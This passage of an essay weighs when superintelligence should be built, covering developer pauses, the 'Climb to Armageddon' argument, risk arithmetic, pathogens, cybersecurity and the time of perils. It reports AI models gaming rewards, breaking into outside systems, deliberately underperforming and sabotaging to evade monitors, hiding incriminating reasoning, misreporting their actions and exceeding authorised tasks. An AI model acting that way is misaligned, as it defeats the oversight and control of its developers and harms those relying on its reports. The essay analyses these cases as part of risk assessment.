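A developer who pauses alone may let a less careful one get ahead. Suppose that a superintelligence from the careful developer would carry a 10 per cent existential risk and one from its rival 20 per cent, and that the rival has a 30 per cent chance of finishing first. The expected risk is 13 per cent. If a pause cuts the careful developer's risk to 9 per cent, it lowers the expected risk only if the rival's chance of finishing first stays below about 36 per cent, so a small improvement in safety can justify only a small increase in that chance.

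The leading companies briefly faced this choice in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how OpenAI slowed work on a new model, Astra, while Anthropic said its safeguards made it unnecessary to pause work on its most capable models. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so a delay had an obvious financial cost. But by the end of the month, Anthropic reported that it had also paused its riskier training for several weeks. Pausing can be less of a disadvantage if a rival pauses too, but a developer deciding whether to go first can't count on that.

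A lead helps safety only if the leader uses it well. Astra uses a looped Transformer, a network that passes its internal results through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more reasoning that doesn't appear as text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody could read how an AI system had reached its decisions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on a common standard for keeping such reasoning readable.

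### A climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon* that safety measures could make the eventual disaster worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Anyone who cared about her would refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, and the higher fall would kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

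Their argument about AI has the same form:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be at the first failure, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not take it.

Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that we should not take AI safety measures. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They offer the argument as a puzzle for anyone who rejects its conclusion, but they think the conclusion is hard to avoid.

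They defend the first premise by arguing that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety is far harder to achieve than destruction, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than doing damage with a random throw. Even if AI made protection and destruction more powerful at the same pace, destruction would occasionally get ahead. These are reasons to doubt that safety could last for ever against AI of unlimited power, but they do not make failure certain, since humanity might stop increasing AI's power at some level or find a lasting solution.

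But doubting the first premise is not enough to defeat the argument. Suppose the choice is between a certain early failure that kills 10,000 people and a possible later one that kills all 8 billion. Counting only those deaths, safety measures are worthwhile only if the chance of the later failure is below 1 in 800,000. This threshold is so low because we assumed that the early failure would end the danger, but people might well rebuild and carry on.

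Cappelen and colleagues consider this reply using the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack 15 times larger, but is obviously right if the other attacks will happen anyway. They answer that later AI disasters are not certain, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. This answer depends on people learning from a disaster, but elsewhere they doubt that people could learn from AI failures fast enough to keep up.

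The second premise also has a limit, because once a climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, going higher makes little difference. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the harm from AI may have no such maximum, since AI could enslave and torture people instead of killing them. Someone concerned only with extinction can still reject the premise for any AI already able to cause it.

Waiting does not satisfy the third premise, which matters most for the question of timing. Chalk takes the climber higher, but a pause keeps her at four feet, so a failure during the pause would involve a system no more powerful than those that already exist. The argument does apply to safety work that encourages developers to go faster, for example by making AI look safe enough to attract more money. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence. To use the argument against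 delay, a defender of early AI would have to add that delay would make the first system to fail more powerful, perhaps through an overhang.

Small failures can still be useful, as the response to the 2026 incidents shows. But researchers can learn from failures they provoke in simulations, so they don't need to leave real systems unprotected.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. The halt came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training environments from the internet, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. Monitoring now uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI held back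 its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

Anthropic had begun earlier, in February, when it discarded three days of training on one model after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults and used those again only after repairing them. In the summer it paused higher-risk environments again while it built a system to block escape attempts.

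Most of this work made it harder for a misbehaving model to do damage, while repairing the training environments removed a likely cause of the misbehaviour. But neither company measured how much its pauses reduced the risk.

Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test in which models could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving very hard security tasks. Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI credits several long-running projects, some of which changed the earliest stage of training, so the two-week pause cannot explain much of the difference.

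Astra, the newer model, behaved better than Sol on the tests but was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages in innocent-looking text.

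The next version lost some of the improvement in behaviour. On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that it was better at finishing complex work. Training a model to overcome obstacles may also make it more likely to exceed the limits it is given.

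That month OpenAI had also halted training and other work involving tools for its most capable systems, after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions. Cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra gave researchers time to look for the cause of its reported deceptive behavior, but OpenAI still plans to use the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

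### No yearly rate

None of these results provides the yearly fall in risk that the timing formula needs. To calculate it, someone would have to estimate the chance that an AI of a given capability causes an existential catastrophe, both now and for an equally capable AI after another year of research. The companies instead measured how often different models misbehaved in particular tests, and both capabilities and safety methods changed from one model to the next.

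The fall from 56 per cent to zero does not show that the risk is gone. If a model makes no forbidden attempt in 1,000 independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, and a widely used model performs far more than 1,000 tasks. The model may also behave differently when it is more capable or no longer classifies its situation as a test.

Deciding whether to wait may not require knowing exactly how fast waiting reduces AI risk. With a 20 per cent risk from AI and Ord's background hazard of about 0.09 per cent a year, another year is worthwhile if it cuts AI's risk by more than about 0.07 of a percentage point. That is a small reduction to expect from a year in which researchers can repair training environments and test new methods on capable models. But a year in which the overhang grows and a careless rival takes the lead might not achieve it, and could even make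 AI more dangerous.

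## Does AI remove other dangers or bring them sooner?

If no new dangers can appear, a successful AI can only reduce the number that remain. But an AI that can do research would also help people invent things, including weapons that nobody would otherwise have built for decades, or ever. Humanity would then face the remaining dangers in quicker succession, with less time to prepare for each one.

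In the example of three dangers, AI carries a 10 per cent risk, nanotechnology 5 per cent and engineered pathogens 3 per cent, for a total risk of 17.1 per cent. If AI comes first and doubles the other two risks while its own stays at 10 per cent, the chance of survival is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.94, and the total risk rises to 23.9 per cent. Civilisations whose AI goes well still face a further risk of 15.4 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent if AI had not changed the other two risks.

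AI could also increase a danger while helping to protect against it. If AI doubles both of the other dangers but then prevents two-thirds of the resulting disasters, the total risk is 14.7 per cent, and meeting AI first still helps. If it prevents only a third of them, the total is 19.4 per cent, and meeting AI first no longer helps. If AI multiplies the other dangers by *m*, meeting it first helps only if it prevents more than 1 − 1/*m* of the disasters. This threshold is half if AI doubles the dangers and nine-tenths if it makes them ten times as large.

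This objection doesn't automatically favour delay, because an AI that arrives in 2060 would also speed up invention and enlarge any dangers still ahead. Delay helps if people spend the extra years building defences, or if some of the dangers have passed by the time AI arrives.

### A century of invention in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, whereas they estimate that the amount of research AI systems could do is growing about 25-fold a year, because each year developers have 2.5 times as much computing power for running AI and use it ten times as efficiently.

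A tenfold increase in research effort would speed up progress less than tenfold, because discoveries get harder to make and researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that making progress ten times as fast would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over a decade, or 10,000-fold after allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the ten years after it matches human effort.

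These growth rates may not last, and thinking can't replace every experiment. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) points out that science depends on observations, some of which take a long time. He still expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks, but he expects new ones to appear.

People would not make decisions faster just because research sped up. If the events of the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Weapons would also become more dangerous. A large aircraft hangar could hold one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth, and a swarm currently costs much less to build than to stop. Robot-run factories could also multiply nuclear arsenals.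 MacAskill and Moorhouse think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely with today's arsenals, but much more likely with vastly larger ones.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that the yearly risk of a global catastrophe would rise significantly for many years. The total risk wouldn't necessarily rise, because, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, inventing things ten times as fast raises the total only if it makes each year more than ten times as dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that it would, and they say they are not arguing that the faster pace would be worse than the usual one.

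Each year could become more dangerous if AI sped up weapons more than defences. In an invented example, a weapon takes 20 years of research, while the defence against it takes 5 years of research and then 10 years of testing, manufacturing and lawmaking. At the usual pace, the defence is ready 5 years before the weapon. If AI makes research ten times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, the weapon arrives after 2 years and the defence after 10½, so people are exposed for 8½ years.

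In this case, speeding up research by more than 50 per cent is enough for the weapon to be ready first. Doing the defensive research instantly would not solve the problem, because the other 10 years of work would remain. AI might shorten that work too, by running the factories or helping regulators assess the results. If all the work went ten times as fast, the defence would again be ready first, but only by six months.

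MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a reason to start early. If developers improved AI's software sooner, there would be less room for sudden improvement once AI began to improve itself, and the period of fastest change would be less extreme. People would have longer to use good AI advice before facing the hardest decisions. This argument depends on an early start spreading the change out. If competition kept the pace just as fast, humanity would face the same rapid change with less preparation.

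### Obedient AI and dangerous users

Nielsen thinks the amount of power AI gives its users matters more than whether machines escape human control, which is the subject of much writing on AI risk. An entirely obedient superintelligence could do great damage if it took orders from Vladimir Putin or from Aum Shinrikyo, a doomsday cult that in the 1980s and 1990s sought weapons to kill nearly all humans. So even someone who finds a machine takeover far-fetched has a reason to worry about AI.

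Nielsen is particularly concerned about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. He thinks somebody will probably discover one eventually if science continues under its present institutions, and that superintelligence would greatly speed up its discovery. If superintelligence were far off, he would probably leave the problem to future generations. Bostrom took almost the opposite position in 2003, when he wanted superintelligence early because of the other dangers.

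People who argue for building AI early assume that a superintelligence that turned out well would protect humanity. But an AI can do exactly what its developers intend without protecting anyone, because they may want to use it for something else. Even if they want it to protect people, someone else may be running an equally capable system without restraints. Alignment research could make this worse by bringing dangerous inventions sooner, since it makes AI more reliable and therefore easier to sell.

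Supporters of early AI can reply that far more people want to prevent a plague than to start one, so most of the world's AI would be working on defence. However, it would have to protect everyone from attackers who can look for the weakest point. Developers might instead train AI to refuse to help with any technology that humanity could not handle. The AI would need to recognise the danger in advance, which is sometimes possible, as when Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction several years before anyone discovered fission. But nearly every capable system would have to refuse, since a determined group would need only one that didn't.

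Nielsen does not try to prove that recipes for ruin exist. Any route to disaster that people can already describe in detail did not take a superintelligence to find, and anyone who found one would have good reason not to publish it. He suspects that physicists and chemists take the possibility more seriously than economists because their training gives them a better sense of how much destructive power the physical world might hold. The size of the danger is therefore a matter of judgement, much like Ord's estimate for unforeseen technologies.

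### What AI adds to the danger from pathogens

There is some experimental evidence on engineered pathogens. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helped beginners with laboratory work of the kind needed to produce a virus. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet but not AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

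Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the central sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result is compatible with AI reducing the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

AI did seem to help people make progress. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69 per cent of its members managed to grow cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. Hong and colleagues also pooled results from five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have lowered the chance of success, left it unchanged or doubled it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

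The researchers' model puts the improvement for the whole central sequence at only 1.3-fold. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task would wrongly give an almost threefold improvement for three tasks. Neither the 1.4 nor the 1.3 can be applied directly to the risk of extinction, because a beginner who finished the course would still be very far from making a pathogen that could end humanity, and the trial did not test experts, who are the people most likely to make one.

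Anthropic assesses its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. CB-2 matters more for existential risk because a new pathogen is more likely to get past existing vaccines and treatments.

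Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, places the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". In July, Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 in the same range. In its more worrying June assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

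How reassuring this is depends on where Anthropic sets its threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic regards the new wording as a clarification, not a substantive change. But a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers could plausibly have met the old description, and it could increase the danger from pathogens even if it can't replace experts.

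The judgement is also hard for outsiders to check. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic depends on tests that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was from May.

Evidence of real misuse is even harder to interpret. WDBO, an American broadcaster, reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicant may have been a would-be attacker or an ordinary virologist. We can't tell from any of this evidence whether AI has doubled the risk from engineered pathogens, but it suggests that the answer will soon depend more on experts than on beginners.

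### AI for medicine and forecasting

The same skills can help people defend themselves. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predicted structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse reckon that this in some ways matches millions of years of researchers' work with experimental methods. Researchers can use such structures to look for drugs and design vaccines. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 leads on most of its life-science tests, including protein design.

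These measurements cover only research, and a new vaccine design still has to reach people before it protects them. A pathogen designed to spread quickly might leave less time than even the Covid vaccines took.

Preventing misuse can get in the way of defence too. Anthropic loosened its restrictions on biology in 2026, and The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* notes that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it is meant to stop. Filters strict enough to block every dangerous request would also block vaccine researchers. Anthropic had used strict filters because its own tests found that the model could give a would-be weapon maker capabilities not available elsewhere.

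AI might also help people foresee dangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to forecast better than the best humans and to earn trust through a track record that anyone can check. Good forecasts would be especially useful for deciding when to build AI, because Ord and the superforecasters disagree so widely about the background hazard. But a good record on short-term forecasts would be weak evidence that an AI system can estimate extinction risk, just as it is for people.

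The most concrete result cited on reasoning is that short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. The same ability to persuade could spread false beliefs, so the benefit depends on who uses the system and for what.

### Finding flaws in software

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders can use the same model for almost the same work. Mythos 5.1 has the strongest overall cyber abilities of any model Anthropic has released. It also powers Claude Security, a service that scans customers' programs for flaws and suggests fixes for people to review.

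A network attack is unlikely to kill everyone by itself, but Nielsen worries that attackers might disable or take over systems that societies depend on, including power grids, banks, supply chains and nuclear forces. Thieves might also steal a powerful AI model and remove its safeguards, which would make the dangers in biology harder to contain. In 2026, AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

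If attackers and defenders run the same model, they will often find the same flaws, so whoever runs it first has an advantage. Anthropic tries to give defenders a head start by giving direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, has stricter filters. Anyone can use it to look for flaws in source code, but the filters sometimes block harmless security work.

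Defenders lose their head start once somebody releases a comparable model without restrictions, and a repair protects only the machines whose owners install it. If a model finds 1,000 flaws in the world's important programs, and people repair 99 per cent of them before attackers get a similar model, ten flaws remain, and an attacker may need only one. But a repaired flaw usually stays repaired, so defenders could eventually get ahead if the number of serious flaws is limited. How quickly they do so depends on programmers and system owners as well as on AI.

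### Can people build the defences first?

People can prepare some defences against pathogens without knowing which pathogen will appear. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend fitting indoor spaces with far-UVC light (a form of ultraviolet that can disinfect air), stockpiling advanced protective equipment, and building systems to identify and track new diseases. People could start all of this without a superintelligence. In the invented example of a defence that takes 10 years to test and manufacture, starting that work before AI speeds up research could close the whole gap.

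Such measures do more good if AI increases the danger. If they halve the risk from pathogens, they lower the total in the original example from 17.1 to 15.8 per cent. If AI doubles both of the other dangers, the same measures lower the total from 23.9 to 21.4 per cent, which is almost twice the reduction. Someone who wants AI early therefore has a strong reason to want these defences even earlier.

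Other dangers can perhaps wait until AI can help. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology to come late in a period of rapid AI-driven progress, and see limited value in preparing for it now. But they think new weapons could arrive before superintelligence can manage them, which is a particular worry for pathogens, since biological research needs no new kind of factory. If AI doubled the risk from pathogens before it could provide any protection, but removed the danger from nanotechnology in time, the total risk would be 15.4 per cent, still lower than the original 17.1.

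With these figures, developing AI first is worthwhile unless it multiplies the pathogen risk by more than about 2.6. The old argument about nanotechnology therefore holds even if AI speeds up invention, provided that nanotechnology is a serious danger and would arrive late. Early AI is much harder to defend as protection against pathogens, because it may make them more dangerous before it makes people safer.

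Whether a defence can come first also depends on the danger. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which would have had very different effects if people had developed it before many countries had long-range missiles. A disease that devastates one population may do little to another that is already immune. But he thinks there may be "dominant" recipes for ruin, against which defence is extremely difficult whichever comes first. An easily made, self-replicating machine might be one, and the main protection would then be for nobody to develop it.

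People have sometimes managed this kind of restraint. In 2024, scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria. These artificial organisms would be made of mirror images of normal molecules, and human immune systems might fail to recognise them. Some of the scientists had been working towards creating such organisms and stopped. A small group with rare skills can reach an agreement like this, but it would be far harder if AI gave those skills to thousands of other people.

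### Protection from narrow tools

The case for building general AI early also depends on the assumption that narrower AI could not provide enough protection. AlphaFold has greatly sped up one part of biology, though it cannot run a laboratory or take over a government. Similar tools could look for unusual genetic sequences in wastewater, suggest vaccine candidates or scan programs for flaws. If they provided enough protection, humanity could have many of the benefits of AI while putting off the largest risk.

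MacAskill and Moorhouse partly support this idea. They stress that AI is not a single technology and that the order in which its applications appear is not fully determined. Funding, data and well-chosen problems can help the protective ones arrive sooner. They mainly want these tools to be ready before a period of very rapid progress begins, not to replace general AI.

In the example, suppose that narrow tools halve the risks from nanotechnology and pathogens. If AI comes last and is no safer for the delay, the total risk is 13.6 per cent. Building AI first would still be better if it removed the other dangers completely, since the total would then be 10 per cent. Waiting would be better than that if it brought AI's risk below about 6.3 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent without the tools.

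Developers can build a narrow AI tool only for a known problem with suitable data, but unforeseen technologies make up a large share of Ord's background hazard. A tool that designs proteins could also help someone design harmful ones. Such a tool wouldn't help persuade rival governments to accept laboratory inspections, though diplomats have negotiated arms treaties without AI.

It is also getting harder to say which tools are narrow. Claude Security does a specific job, but the model behind it can write essays, do mathematics and help with biology. In software at least, some of the best protection now comes from general models, which their developers are trying to make more general still. Defenders could still use existing models to repair software and improve vaccines while developers hold back stronger ones. This would reduce the other dangers without adding the risk of building superintelligence.

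## Would a successful AI end the danger from other technologies?

People would keep inventing things after a successful superintelligence was built. To bring existential security, the superintelligence would have to prevent every later invention from destroying humanity for as long as humanity lasts, which may take much more than alignment.

### How far the risk must fall

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad measures the value of reducing existential risk in centuries of human life. Suppose that every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk *r*. Humanity then lasts on average for another (1 − r)/r centuries, which is four if the risk is 20 per cent. Removing all of this century's risk would add only one century to the average, because the risk in later centuries would stay the same.

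An AI that permanently halved the risk would do somewhat better, raising humanity's average survival time from four centuries to nine, as a commenter called titotal points out under Harris's *Summary* (2023) of Thorstad's paper. Catastrophe would still be certain eventually, so total existential risk would still be 100 per cent. The risk would have to fall to about 0.001 per cent a century for humanity to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years. Ord's estimate for the dangers other than AI, 8.7 per cent, is more than 8,000 times as high.

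The benefit of temporary protection may not outweigh the risk of building AI. Suppose that an AI carries a 10 per cent existential risk and, if it goes well, removes Ord's other dangers for a hundred years, after which they return. Humanity would then last 10.3 centuries on average, compared with 10.5 if it never built the AI. The protection would have to last about 117 years for the two averages to be equal.

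The value of early AI therefore depends on a steep and lasting fall in risk. The claim that such a fall is coming is known as the time of perils hypothesis, and people often credit it to the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that existential risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. In Thorstad's model the perilous period lasts *N* centuries with a risk of *r* in each, and the risk afterwards is *q*. If *v* is the value of one century, the safe future is worth V = v(1 − q)/q. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

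fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹fV

The first term is the benefit during the perilous period, and this benefit is never more than one century. The second term is the benefit from a better chance of reaching safety, and it is large only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the perilous risk is 20 per cent a century.

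| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

In this model, the perilous period has a fixed length, but defenders of early AI think AI would end it. If they are right, building AI sooner would shorten the time humanity is exposed to the other dangers. At Ord's figure of 8.7 per cent a century, humanity has an 83 per cent chance of surviving those dangers for two centuries and a 63 per cent chance of surviving them for five. Building AI early has this benefit only if AI does end the perilous period.

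### Would the risk fall without AI?

Thorstad doubts that the perilous period will end. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, but future technology will be more powerful still, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise. He considers several reasons for expecting the risk to fall and finds none of them strong enough.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad objects that neither explains why this would happen, or how more wisdom would reduce the risk so much. He also doubts that economic growth will reduce it enough. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, the danger comes from consumption, and a rich society can make itself safer by moving workers into the safety sector. Thorstad replies that bioterrorism and misaligned AI come from technology, and that more workers can't always make a technology safe. The later version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner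 partly answers this objection by making technology the source of danger, but it still assumes that society spends wisely.

Settling other planets would help against asteroids, which are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Thorstad (2022) notes in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that natural risks are only a tiny part of Ord's estimate of total existential risk. The larger dangers come from people and their machines, which would travel with the settlers.

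If Thorstad is right about all this, superintelligence is the best remaining candidate for ending the time of perils. He does not argue against it, and sets AI aside in a footnote because it raises too many difficult questions for one paper. Larks, another commenter on Harris's summary, found this very unsatisfactory because AGI seemed to be the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. But titotal thinks Thorstad was right to leave AI out, and calls the idea that an aligned AI would fix everything forever "severely unproven".

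In an online discussion, Thorstad accepted that even a one-in-a-million chance that a strong version of the hypothesis is true would, on many assumptions, make reducing existential risk astronomically valuable. But a huge future is a reason to lower total risk by whatever means work best, which may include waiting until AI is safer rather than building it early.

### More than alignment

In the most direct reply to Thorstad, also written under Harris's summary, Wei Dai argues that technology may keep producing surprises for a while but might eventually reach maturity, when people have nearly as much control over nature as is feasible. Civilisation could then build a system of surveillance and defence against every known existential risk without worrying that somebody would invent a new one. Wei Dai guesses that there is perhaps a 20 per cent chance that the universe contains a threat with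 no defence, or none that anyone could afford.

If technological progress eventually stops, the risk could fall steeply and stay low. But humanity would have to survive until then, and nobody knows how long that would take, even with a superintelligence doing the research. Technology might also have no limit.

David Bernard, in a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lists further conditions for aligned AI to end the time of perils. The AI must be capable enough to deal with the other existential risks. It must also stop any misaligned AI that others build, and stay aligned indefinitely, through every later version and every attempt to corrupt it. An AI that simply obeys its users must never come under the control of anyone destructive. The last condition is that no danger unforeseen by people and their AI systems strikes first.

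If each of these five conditions had a 75 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, there would be a 24 per cent chance that all of them held. In the example with three dangers, if AI had that chance of giving full protection and otherwise gave none, waiting would be better as long as it cut AI's risk from 10 per cent to below 8.2 per cent. If protection were certain, waiting would have to cut the risk to below 2.3 per cent. The conditions are probably not independent, since an AI that can foresee new weapons may also be good at stopping rival AI systems. Bernard doesn't estimate the conditions' probabilities and thinks they need far more research.

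Some of the conditions may also conflict. Bernard notes that developers might have to limit an AI's abilities to keep it aligned, and the resulting system could be safe but too weak to protect anyone.

### Better defences

A superintelligence could try to make dangerous inventions harmless, for example by designing vaccines, air filters and secure software that work against anything an attacker might use. This is the most attractive route because nobody would need to watch anyone else or give anything up.

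A successful AI would end the danger from other technologies only if an affordable defence exists for every dangerous one, which depends on physics and biology as well as on intelligence. Bernard thinks existing evidence can't settle whether future biology will favour attackers or defenders. We may be unable to prevent some natural events, such as gamma-ray bursts. Wars between great powers could be even harder to prevent, because the obstacle is political.

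Defences can also be dangerous. Fully protecting the Earth against asteroids would require the ability to deflect large ones, but Thorstad reports that Ord and others think developing this ability would be a bad idea. Miners and armies would want the same technology, and their use of it would be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away. An aligned AI could explain this danger to its owners, but they might still want the technology as a weapon.

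### Agreement among states

If there is no defence against a weapon, people have to refrain from building it. Bostrom's *The vulnerable world hypothesis* attributes humanity's exposure to gaps in policing and in coordination between states. A superintelligence might help states coordinate by drafting treaties that suit everyone, predicting what would happen without them and checking that each side complies.

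But governments would have to prefer a treaty to an advantage over their rivals. Suppose two rival governments each own a superintelligence that is aligned with its owner. If one government wants to dominate the other, its AI will help it try. The two countries could still destroy each other even if both systems were perfectly aligned, because alignment doesn't resolve the conflict between their owners' aims.

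Thorstad doubts that even complete unity would reduce existential risk enough. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's population merged with all the others into one state that cared about everyone, the new state would have 20 times as many people to protect, and so at most 20 times as much reason to reduce the risk. For India and China, which each have more than 15 per cent, the increase would be less than sevenfold. He thinks the risk has to fall by far more than that. He probably underrates agreement, because the risk need not fall in proportion to the rise in a state's interest in safety. Two countries in an arms race may both badly want to stop but be unable to trust each other. A treaty that both could verify might remove nearly all the danger from that race without making either country care more about humanity.

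If a small group could build the weapon, even a perfect treaty between governments would not remove the danger. Every government would also have to police its own people, and one that failed would put everyone at risk.

### One dominant power

A single power strong enough to stop everyone else could close both gaps. Bostrom calls this a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency might be a world government, a dictatorship or an AI. To become a singleton, the owner of a superintelligence would need a large enough lead to prevent anyone from building a rival, and would then have to keep that position for as long as dangerous technologies existed.

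Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a hopeful scenario in which the people who control AGI agree to a moratorium and use their systems to enforce it with as little force as possible. They then work out how to give an AI good values of its own, and hand control to it before somebody ruthless takes over. Herd's central premise is that people will become more sensible once they face real AGI, and he asks for help judging how likely that is. One commenter adds that preventing anyone else from taking over the world for the foreseeable future might be much easier than controlling it for ever. That would give people more time, but the protection would last only as long as the enforcement.

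Enforcement would also have to be nearly perfect. If a thousand groups tried over a century to build a weapon that could end humanity, keeping the total risk to 1 per cent would require each group's chance of evading enforcement to be about 1 in 100,000. A police force that caught 99 per cent of them would miss ten. If someone could make the weapon in a small laboratory, the police would have to watch nearly every laboratory, and perhaps nearly every home.

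The Next Web (2019) lists four ways in which Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world might become stable: restricting technology, ensuring that no large population has the usual human range of motives, extremely effective policing, and effective global governance. A tyrant would want the same powers. A ruler with machines to watch people and carry out orders would no longer depend on police and soldiers who might refuse, and a superintelligence that blocked every rival would also prevent revolutions. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

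Suppose such a power had a one-off 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, and otherwise removed every other danger. This would be worse than facing Ord's 8.7 per cent risk for one century, but better than facing it for two, when the total risk would reach 16.6 per cent. A risk that recurred with each new ruler would be much worse. If a new ruler took over every 25 years and each had a 2 per cent chance of making the tyranny permanent, the risk would be 7.8 per cent a century, almost as high as Ord's figure.

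If alignment means obedience, it doesn't remove this danger, because an AI that faithfully enforced a wise government's rules would do the same for the next government, even a tyrannical one. Developers could instead build an AI that refused to support a tyrant, but they would have to decide what counts as tyranny, and a mistake would be hard to correct in an AI that nobody could overrule.

A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that Bostrom discusses the downsides of surveillance and global governance, and would agree that totalitarianism is an enormous risk. Bostrom thinks the strength of the case for these measures is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too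 much on governance. If he is right, a dominant power would create a risk of tyranny without doing much to reduce other dangers.

### Many systems that watch one another

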